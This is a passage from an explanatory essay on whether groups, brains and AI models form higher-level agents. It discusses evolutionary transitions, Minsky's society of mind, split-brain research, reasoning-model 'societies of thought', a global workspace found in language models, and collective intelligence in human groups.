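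Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Their paper appeared in *Science Advances* on 14 February 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*. They argue that a step can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages that took the same step may have died out, as *Paulinella* might have done. The first lineage to succeed may also have taken all the available space, or destroyed the conditions it needed to originate. Life, for example, probably began in air without oxygen and then added oxygen to it.

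To explain the timing, they suggest that each step had to wait until the environment allowed it. They discuss several conditions but concentrate on oxygen:

| What needs the oxygen | Minimum, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the eukaryotic cell | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | About 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | By 420–400 million years ago |
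| Open fire | At least 87.8% | By about the same time |

On this account, humans could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, so luck isn't needed to explain their late arrival. The account works less well for the eukaryotic cell. If the cell appeared long after 2.2 billion years ago, something other than a lack of oxygen must have caused the rest of the delay. The oxygen also came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a fluke, the whole timetable was too. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They expect observations of other planets to help settle the question, because oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if they are right, and rare if photosynthesis was a hard step.

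If Carter's argument holds and the eukaryotic cell was one of the hard steps, the merger of two unrelated cells was among the least likely events in evolution. If Mills and colleagues are right, such a merger may have been fairly likely once there was enough oxygen and no established competitor. Even then, it would be easy only under the right conditions, as clumping is for yeast.

### What organises a group before selection can act on it?

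Natural selection can improve bodies because they vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Before a transition, no such bodies exist, so selection among them can't explain how the first ones became organised. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, note that even describing a transition without circularity is hard, because the transition itself produces the individuals, units of selection and inheritance at the new level.

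In *Design for an Individual*, Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) use learning theory to suggest how individuals combine into larger ones. They observe that all individuals consist of parts that used to be individuals themselves, and they look to the relationships between those parts for the cause of the transition. As in the ecosystem model, these relationships can change by Hebb's rule while selection still acts only on the parts. The group would then be partly organised before selection could act on it as a whole.

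*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of relationship that evolve. Developmental relationships affect which variants appear, ecological ones affect which variants do well, and reproductive ones affect what the offspring inherit. If two microbes feed on each other's waste, selection on each might favour staying close to the other, then relying on it, and finally dividing at the same time. The pair would then be inherited together, and selection could begin to favour some pairs over others.

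Supporters of the standard theory, multilevel selection, can reply that it already covers such cases. As Prieto summarises the theory in *Individuality and selection redux*, selection shifts to the new, higher level and is suppressed at the lower one. At first, a group only has to affect how well its members reproduce, as a clump does when it carries its cells to the bottom of a tube. Groups that produce new groups can come later.

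The initial organisation can also come from the environment. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that ecological structures can impose heritable differences in fitness on groups from outside. The yeast experiments fit this well, since the researchers decided every day which part of the tube would survive. In the first clusters, the share of dying cells was unrelated to how fast a cluster settled, but by 60 transfers the two were closely related. The division of labour therefore developed after selection had begun to act on clusters, and the original clumping needed only one mutation. This sequence doesn't require the cells' relationships to have learned anything beforehand.

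The two theories may also overlap. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* expresses the standard theory in terms of learning, which suggests that "learning" may sometimes be another name for the process that theory describes. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, treats the new individuals as summaries of lower-level evolutionary processes. On that view, there may be less to explain than the question implies.

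The learning theory could be most useful for explaining how unrelated partners merge, because kinship doesn't align their interests. But Hebbian learning doesn't stop cheating, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. Suppressing cheats is a central part of most transitions, so the theory would have to be combined with something like a bottleneck or shared inheritance. Watson, Levin and Buckley published their proposal as a hypothesis, and the yeast results give no particular reason to prefer it. There would be a reason to prefer it if a community of microbes became organised without any selection among communities.

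### Reproducing without a goal

Something that reproduces is not necessarily an agent. A snowflake cluster grows, sheds offspring and passes on its size, but its cells have the same shape throughout. An observer can predict its behavior from how its cells divide and where its branches break, without ascribing a goal to the whole cluster. Conversely, a football team tries to win matches but has no offspring.

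The same distinction applies to partnerships between people and machines. Rainey argues that humans and AI devices could become a new unit of reproduction if children received copies of the algorithms in their parents' devices. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts this as a useful question but asks what further organisation would make such a pair a cognitive individual. Inheriting a device along with genes would not by itself give the person and the device a shared memory or a common aim.

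The number of major transitions therefore differs from the number of times evolution has produced a higher-level agent. Animals clearly belong in both counts, and many insect colonies probably do. Plants and fungi belong in the count of agents only if growing towards light or food is enough for agency. That count would leave out clusters like those of snowflake yeast but include wolf packs that hunt together, even though a pack doesn't reproduce as a unit.

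## Is a single mind, human or artificial, a society of agents?

A person is a higher-level agent made of cells, but it is unclear whether anything between the cells and the person is also an agent. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small agents. Some researchers now say something similar about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Either proposal supports the network view only if the parts have goals of their own, and the rival view denies that they do.

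### Minsky's mindless agents

Minsky's best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others: Begin picks a spot, Add puts another block on the tower, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put, which rely on still simpler agents for seeing, grasping, moving and releasing. Someone watching the whole group would say that it knows how to build towers, even though Builder only turns other agents on and off and Grasp only closes a hand.

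Minsky deliberately made the parts simple because he wanted to explain intelligence in terms of things that have none. An explanation that relied on clever parts would leave their cleverness unexplained. Most of his "agents" therefore pursue no goals. One can predict what Grasp will do just by knowing what switches it on. Builder and its helpers together come closer to pursuing a goal, because if a block is missing, Find looks for another and the tower still goes up.

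Some of Minsky's agents also conflict. The child's Play agent controls both Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked, Play loses control to Eat or Sleep, and the child leaves the blocks. This explanation is attractive, but Minsky didn't test it, and growing hunger alone would explain the same behaviour.

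### Columns that vote

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, divides the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, into about 150,000 columns and argues that each one learns models of whole objects. A column connected to one fingertip would learn where the rim, handle and base of a mug are. One touch is rarely enough to identify an object, so the columns compare the possibilities through long-range connections, a process Hawkins calls voting.

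Suppose three fingers, each sending input to a different column, touch an object in a dark cupboard. The first feels a rim, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a jug. The second feels a handle, which could belong to a mug, a jug or a pan. The third feels a smooth, straight side, which in this kitchen could belong to a mug, a bowl or a pan. Only the mug is on all three lists, so the columns settle on it in one grasp, whereas a single finger would have to feel several parts of the object.

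This is a collective capability but not composition, because Hawkins's columns make guesses without pursuing goals. He argues that a model of the world has no goals, and that goals come from the system that uses it, which in people includes evolutionarily older parts of the brain. Some neuroscientists also doubt that columns are working units. In *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams (2005) noted that some squirrel monkeys have a well-known type of column in their visual cortex and others lack it, with no apparent effect on their sight.

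### Two halves of one brain

The brain's two hemispheres are the best candidates for separate agents inside a human head. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects them. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested these "split-brain" patients by flashing words to one side of a point they were looking at. A word on the left reaches the right hemisphere, which in most people can't speak. Patients shown a word there would say they had seen nothing, but could pick out the named object by touch with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Sperry concluded that the operation had left them with two separate streams of consciousness.

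In another test, Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and the right hemisphere a snowy scene. From a set of pictures, the right hand chose a chicken and the left hand a shovel. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it apparently made up a reason that fitted what it had seen. Some patients also showed signs of conflicting goals after the operation, with one hand undoing what the other was doing, such as unbuttoning a shirt that the other was buttoning.

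Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, challenged the view that split-brain patients have two minds. They tested two patients with shapes that appeared anywhere in view. Both could report the presence and location of shapes on either side, with either hand or in speech. If each hemisphere had its own mind, a patient should have been able to report shapes on the left only with the left hand, and shapes on the right only with the right hand or in speech. The patients could not, however, compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not.

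Gazzaniga and other critics replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other causes, such as a slight movement of the head. The hemispheres also remain connected through deeper parts of the brain, and each has some control over the arm on its own side, so two separate minds could coordinate well enough to look like one. Pinto's experiment had only two patients and can't exclude this, but it does show that the classic results don't hold for everyone who has had the operation.

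Even if split-brain surgery creates two minds, it doesn't follow that there were two before. A flatworm cut in half becomes two worms, but that doesn't mean it was two worms to begin with. Split-brain research does support the more modest claim that how far a brain acts as a unit depends on the connections within it.

### Modules and agents

A module is a part that does one job largely by itself. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache list recognising faces, parsing sentences and maintaining posture among the jobs the brain does automatically. A module can be very sophisticated without being an agent. When a face-recognition module responds to two dots and a line on a cloud, it is doing its usual job on unusual input, and saying that it wants to find faces adds nothing to the explanation. The system that controls posture is closer to an agent, because when someone pushes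 the body, it uses different muscles to keep the body upright.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, wrote in an online discussion that he expects the first AGI to be a composite in much the way that a human mind can be modelled as one. A commenter replied that several agents are a very poor model of a human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and of little use even where it can be applied. The commenter expected AGI based on language models to have components with different abilities, none of them much like an agent.

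In the same discussion, Kulveit stressed that a higher-level agent need not be more powerful than its members. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has a little agency of its own, though far less than the students in it. He also hoped that a mathematical theory of such levels would help describe how values change over time. This is a reason to study agents at several levels, but it doesn't show that the parts of a brain are agents, as the students clearly are.

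In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Kulveit describes a brain with two very different kinds of parts. He guesses that evolution first built control circuits that keep things like body temperature within limits, and later connected them to a general network that learns to predict sensory input. The circuits supply a few fixed expectations, such as that the body will be warm. When the body gets cold, the network can't remove the mismatch by changing the expectation, so the person has to act. Over the years, the person learns to expect to be wearing a sweater on a cold day, and this expectation works as a goal.

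In this picture, the old circuits have targets but hardly any model of the world, while the network has a rich model but no drives of its own. Goal-directed behaviour comes from the two together, as with the actor and critic described earlier. If Kulveit's guess is right, the connection between them explains much of human agency, even though neither is much of an agent alone.

### Voices in a reasoning model

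Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) revive Minsky's idea for AI in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, arguing that reasoning models do well partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and ordinary models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 derive from the same base model, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of training for reasoning. QwQ-32B has a similar counterpart.

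Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the conversational behaviours in each reasoning trace. Reasoning models write longer traces, which have more room for these behaviours, so the researchers adjusted for length and compared answers to the same problems.

| Behaviour in the trace | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with its ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and answers it | 34.5 percentage points more often | 45.9 points more often |
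| Shifts to another perspective | 21.3 points | 37.8 points |
| Reconciles conflicting views | 19.1 points | 34.4 points |

These behaviours were more common on harder problems. On a chemistry question, for example, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained objections to its own proposals, while DeepSeek-V3 reached a wrong answer without raising any. The ordinary models rarely showed these behaviours, whatever their size. The gap is large, so training for reasoning almost certainly changes the style of the text. It is harder to establish whether that style reflects several perspectives.

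Gemini also estimated the number of voices in each trace and assigned each voice a personality and a field of expertise. It found five in the chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker and one good at recalling similar reactions. To test this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

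But every debate had at least two speakers. The test shows that the judge can separate voices when several people are talking, but not how many it would find in the notes of one careful person. A chemist who writes "could it be benzene? No, there are too few double bonds" has asked a question, answered it and disagreed with herself. Running the judge on laboratory notebooks, each by one author, would have helped test this. If it found five personalities in those too, five voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace would be much weaker evidence of a society of agents.

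### Strengthening a feature for surprise

To test whether the conversational style causes better reasoning, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From its 32,768 features, they picked one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!". About 66% of the texts in which this feature was active were conversational.

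The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers added the feature to the model's activity as it wrote each word, or subtracted it, over 1,024 problems:

| Change to the feature | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Subtracted | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Added | 54.8% |

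Adding the feature also led to more questions and more shifts and conflict between perspectives, so the experiment is causal evidence that something connected with this style helps. But it also led to nearly six more checks of a result against the target per trace, and to more backtracking and intermediate goals. Checking is most of the skill in Countdown. In the researchers' statistical model, these strategies account for about 22% of the gain in accuracy. The other 78% is not explained by the strategies they counted, but that alone doesn't show that it came from a dialogue.

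Two results count against the social explanation. Subtracting the surprise feature reduced all four conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, so those behaviours apparently contributed little to the unaltered model's score. Strengthening a random conversational feature also raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation. If conversation in general were responsible, random conversational features should have come closer to the 27.7-point gain from surprise. A simpler explanation is that "Oh!" and "wait" usually come before a second look at the problem, even when a person is working alone.

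### Training small models to reason

Kim and colleagues also trained two small models, each with about 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct answers and the right format, but not conversation. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved almost no Countdown problems at first and about 58% after 250 steps of training. Self-questioning and conflict between approaches became more common as it trained. By step 120, the judge identified two personas in an example trace, and the word "we" had begun to appear.

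The pronoun "we" is weak evidence, since mathematicians who work alone use it too. The way the behaviours developed is more informative. Shifts of perspective declined again after about step 160, as the model began to find answers with fewer of them, and reconciliation hardly increased. The paper interprets this as a sign that the approaches competed instead of working together. That is more like one person trying several approaches to a problem than a group reaching agreement.

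In another experiment, the models first learned from either written dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, and then went through reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 38% after 40 steps when it started with dialogues and 28% when it started with monologues. The difference was larger for Llama-3.2-3B, which reached 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues after 150 steps. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen learned more slowly than with dialogues but eventually caught up. Starting with dialogues about arithmetic also helped with a very different task, speeding up how quickly models later learned to tell true political headlines from false ones.

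These results suggest that the dialogue format matters. But dialogues also usually contain doubts, failed attempts and corrections that a straight monologue lacks, and the paper doesn't compare them with monologues in which a single speaker makes and corrects the same mistakes. All the models in the paper are also much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those systems.

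One model writes every line of a simulated dialogue, using the same parameters, and each "voice" has access to everything the others have written. No voice has its own memory or persists when another takes over, so the dialogue is not a set of coupled agents. Separate models that debate differ because each can hold information that the others lack. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. Either way, a single training process produced all of it, so the finding fits the monolithic view as long as an integrated system can benefit from imitating a group.

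### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory, which the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the human brain as many specialised modules that mostly work in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the modules. The theory explains how a mind can have many parts and still act as one, without treating the parts as agents.

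Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. For every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern in those numbers makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. For each layer, they averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

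*J* = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

The average matters because a pattern can raise the chance of a word by accident in one text. If it adds 1 to the word's score in one of 1,000 texts and nothing in the rest, its average effect is 0.001. A pattern that adds 0.2 in every text averages 0.2, and is much more likely to stand for the idea itself. These patterns make up what the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

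The researchers had selected the patterns only because the model could put them into words, but found that it also reasoned with them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the J-space. The researchers replaced it with "French" and asked the model questions. It said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

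The three wrong answers suggest integration, since different tasks all relied on the same entry. The fluent Spanish shows that other processes worked without it. A similar mismatch occurs when a split-brain patient denies seeing a word while the left hand picks out the object it names. Hardly anyone would infer that Claude contains a French-believing agent and a Spanish-writing one, so a mismatch between what a system reports and what it does is weak evidence for two agents in a person as well.

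Removing the strongest J-space patterns had a similarly selective effect. Across fourteen tasks, the model could still classify the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions, but it fell well below a smaller Claude model on tasks such as summarising, translating and reasoning in several steps. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing stores information the model would otherwise have to hold in the workspace. If so, the questions and answers in a reasoning trace could be one system's working notes, which would not require separate participants.

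The workspace is also small. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six were in it at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the model read a list containing 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after a few names, including those it had not yet read, because the model was representing the category. The animals quickly disappeared once the list moved on to colours.

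Another experiment gave the model a blend of two country names instead of one. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, its activity switched sharply to representing one country or the other. The model therefore settled on one interpretation before most of its later processing. In Hawkins's theory, columns settle on a single interpretation, such as a mug, in a similar way.

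Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark. They point out that nobody designed the model with a workspace and that the separation between shared and automatic processing arose in training because it was useful. They also list differences between the model and the brain, including that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction.

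Anthropic studied its own models, so independent checks are important. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He expects such a workspace to exist because, when many later processes might need the same fact, one common format is more efficient than a separate format for each. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" before it is clear whether a question about sport will follow. He is less sure of the finer details, some of which may not hold in other models.

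Patrick Butlin and colleagues, writing in the same collection, accept that some of the model's representations are available for both reporting and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream. Some might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each through its own mechanism with little influence on the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found that certain components of the model preferentially pass J-space content from one word to the next, but Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive because the components may carry only fragments of that content.

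If the doubts about the model's unity are right, the model is less integrated than "workspace" implies, but that would not make it a society of agents. Gurnee and colleagues give no evidence of self-contained modules, let alone modules with goals. Their closest result to internal disagreement is the word "BUT", which appeared in the J-space when they made the model begin an answer that went against its preferences. The model did not go on to argue for the option it preferred. To show that a separate agent was objecting, they would have to find something that kept pursuing its own aim across different situations.

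A unified workspace would not make the model a single agent either. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a model that had learned only to predict text, and the workspace's contents did not consistently reflect anyone's point of view. After the further training that turns the model into an assistant, the assistant's reactions appeared in the workspace even while the model was still reading the user's message.

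## When do human groups think better than their members?

People are agents by any definition, so human groups show what happens when the parts are beyond dispute. In the simplest kind of group, the members only vote. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

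If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. The gain depends on independence, which a group can easily lose. If two of the five copy a third, those three votes always form a majority, and the group does no better than the person they copy.

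The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is usually wrong, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When five independent people are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) object that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption, and they prove a weaker theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose one in six questions on a quiz is a trick question, and everyone is right 20% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest. Each person averages 70%. Five people voting average 79%, and no crowd can exceed 83%, because a large crowd gets every trick question wrong. In *Jury Theorems*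 (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a tension between independence and competence. In the quiz, errors are independent when the trick questions are considered separately, but voters are not competent on those questions.

By voting, the five are right 84% of the time, which none of them achieves alone. This is a collective capability, but it doesn't make the five a collective agent, since the result would be the same if they were strangers who had posted their answers without knowing about one another.

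### How copying wastes information

Copying can harm a group even when it is sensible for each person. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier people chose. If the first two pick the same restaurant, the third should join them even if her own hint favours the other one, because two hints outweigh one. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth person and everyone after that are in the same position.

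Suppose people choose between two restaurants in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and each person's own judgment is right with probability 0.7. The first two people are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they agree, everyone after them follows their choice. If they disagree, the third person is effectively in the same position as the first. The queue therefore settles on the worse restaurant with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. A queue of a thousand people is hardly more reliable than a majority vote of five people who judge independently.

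In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked Swiss students to estimate facts such as the length of a border. Seeing other people's estimates made the students more confident and their answers more alike, but it did not make the group more accurate.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

Most groups also talk and divide up work. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are better at thinking in general, as some people are. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in people's scores.

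In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for 18%. A group's score on the main factor predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the main factor accounted for 44% of the variation.

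These percentages are less impressive than they seem. Five unrelated tasks would still give each factor 20%. The average correlation between tasks in the first study was 0.28, which is enough to give the main factor about (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%. When Woolley and colleagues counted only the variation the tasks shared, the main factor's share fell to 31%.

The most striking result was how weakly the members' own intelligence predicted the group's:

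| Feature of the group | Correlation with the group factor |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Unequal turns in conversation (some groups only) | −0.41 |

The members' average intelligence accounts for about 2% of the variation between groups, which is the square of the correlation. One reason may be that the researchers assigned people to groups at random. The average score of three randomly chosen people varies 58% as much as individual scores do, so average intelligence can explain less of the difference between groups. The eye test is also hard to interpret. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* found that it predicted performance equally well in groups that communicated only by text, so it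 probably measures more than the ability to read faces.

Credé and Howardson (*The Structure of Group Task Performance*, 2017) re-examined six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was insufficient. The factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and they argued that statistical artefacts may have inflated even that. For example, a group that doesn't try will score badly on everything, which makes the tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (*Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, 2018) replied that the data do not support this explanation.

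The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* by Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The best predictor of this factor was how a group collaborated, ahead of its members' skill. Carnegie Mellon University put the ratio at about two to one in *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But the researchers measured collaboration in the groups themselves, so it may be more closely tied to the outcome than any test of individuals.

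Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same research programme. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that Woolley's team and its collaborators had succeeded in every attempt to reproduce the factor, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Independent researchers may have used less suitable tasks, but a pattern this complete is a reason not to rely on the larger analysis to settle the disagreement.

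Studies also disagree on how much individual ability matters. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found almost no correlation (0.06) between members' average intelligence and group performance in five samples, while earlier reviews had found 0.28. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, however, concluded that members' average individual scores accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

The evidence still supports a modest finding that groups which do well on one task tend to do well on similar ones, and that the way members work together matters. It is doubtful that a single factor explains this. Even Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), who used the data from the same 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, prefer a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning beneath the general one.

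A general factor compares groups with other groups, not with their own members, so a group could rank first on every task and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. The checkers games are more relevant to agency. An observer could predict a group's moves fairly well by assuming that the group wanted to win, so three strangers had become a simple collective agent within hours. This is evidence that it can be easy for people to combine into such an agent, but these strangers already shared a language, and the researchers had given them a goal.

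### Why groups fall short of their best member

Independent voting can waste expertise. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. If all five votes count equally, the majority is right only 79% of the time. With these numbers, the group does best by following the expert every time, because her vote is stronger evidence than the other four combined. It can only do this if it can tell who the expert is.

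Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, which limits how well discussion pools their members' knowledge. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Ann has six strengths, and each panel member knows about a different two. Ben has four, and everyone knows about all of them. Each member arrives preferring Ben by four strengths to two, although Ann would win by six to four if they pooled everything. If each member mentions each fact they know with probability one-half, a strength of Ben's comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and a strength of Ann's with probability 50%. On average, the panel hears 3.5 points for Ben and three for Ann.

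In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced experiments in which the facts needed to identify the best option are scattered among a group's members. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 25 years of these experiments in 2012 and found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

Coordination also takes time. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, while 50 people form 1,225. Dividing the 50 into ten teams, each with a leader who talks to the other leaders, reduces the number of pairs to 145. But then a fact that matters to another team has to pass through two leaders, either of whom may leave it out, so the team that needs it may never learn it.

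### Techniques that nobody could invent alone

Cumulative culture is the strongest case of people achieving together what none could achieve alone. *It's not who you know* defines it as innovations accumulating and becoming more complex over time, which requires both new ideas and learning from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then let parts of it stand for days before baking them. Boiling removes the bitter taste but leaves enough poison to cause illness after years of eating the root, so someone experimenting alone would see no reason to continue with the extra steps.

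Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich proposed in 2016 that a society works as a "collective brain". *Small steps for mankind* summarises their view that an inventor is a meeting point for previously separate ideas. A larger and better-connected population should therefore invent more and lose less knowledge.

Henrich had published a model of the forgetting in 2004. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by *α*, but copies vary by an amount that depends on *β*, and a few turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

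−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill rises only if enough people try to copy it. The population needs about 616 learners to avoid losing skill if *α* is seven times *β*, and about 1,674 if *α* is eight times *β*. Harder techniques require much larger populations, if learners really can find and copy the best person.

Laboratory experiments partly support the idea. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of two to 16 people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups lost less knowledge and improved their designs more often. In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn image editing over ten "generations". Learners improved steadily when they could draw on five people from the previous generation, but not when they could draw on only one. In a similar experiment with knots, learners with a single teacher lost skill faster. But Christine Caldwell and Ailsa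 Millen (2010) found no such advantage for paper aeroplanes, perhaps because one good example is enough for something so simple.

Accurate copying is as important as group size. If a technique has 20 steps and learners get each one right 95% of the time, only 36% get the whole technique right. At 99% accuracy per step, 82% do. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes more accurate copying to language, shared attention and teaching. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions only if copying was more than 85% accurate, even when most individuals already learned from others. When they started out learning mostly alone, the threshold was close to 100%. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may exaggerate how hard it is for cumulative culture to evolve.

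This supports only part of the network view. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) claims that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. But larger brains evolved along with culture in the simulations, which suggest that individuals first had to become very good at copying. Contact alone was not enough, which is consistent with Liimatainen's concession that changes in the individual came first.

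### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

Henrich designed his model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had stopped making bone tools more than 3,000 years earlier. Henrich argued that too few people remained in contact to sustain difficult skills.

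Critics doubt both the Tasmanians' loss of technology and the model used to explain it. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their way of life. Bone tools may have been useful mainly for making warm clothing, which mattered less after the ice age ended. Some mainland tools that the Tasmanians lacked may have appeared only after the separation, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the model's central assumption, that people learn from the best craftsman, is unrealistic because people in small societies often learn from their parents.

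Some comparative evidence supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. But ten societies is a small sample, and Tasmania is a single case, with no comparison island that differed only in isolation. The experiments are better evidence than Tasmania that a shortage of teachers can erode a skill.

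Cumulative culture is a collective capability, not an agent. In Henrich's model, a population that is losing a skill does nothing to get it back, because each learner is only trying to copy someone. By contrast, a guild that noticed the decline and began training apprentices would be acting to restore the skill.

### Markets and firms

The same test distinguishes markets from firms. A market has no target price or level of consumption. After a bad wheat harvest, the price rises and people eat less bread, which can look like an effort to save wheat. But if people lose their taste for bread, the market settles at a new price just as readily. We can predict both changes by adding up what buyers and sellers want, and assuming that the market has its own goal would not improve the prediction.

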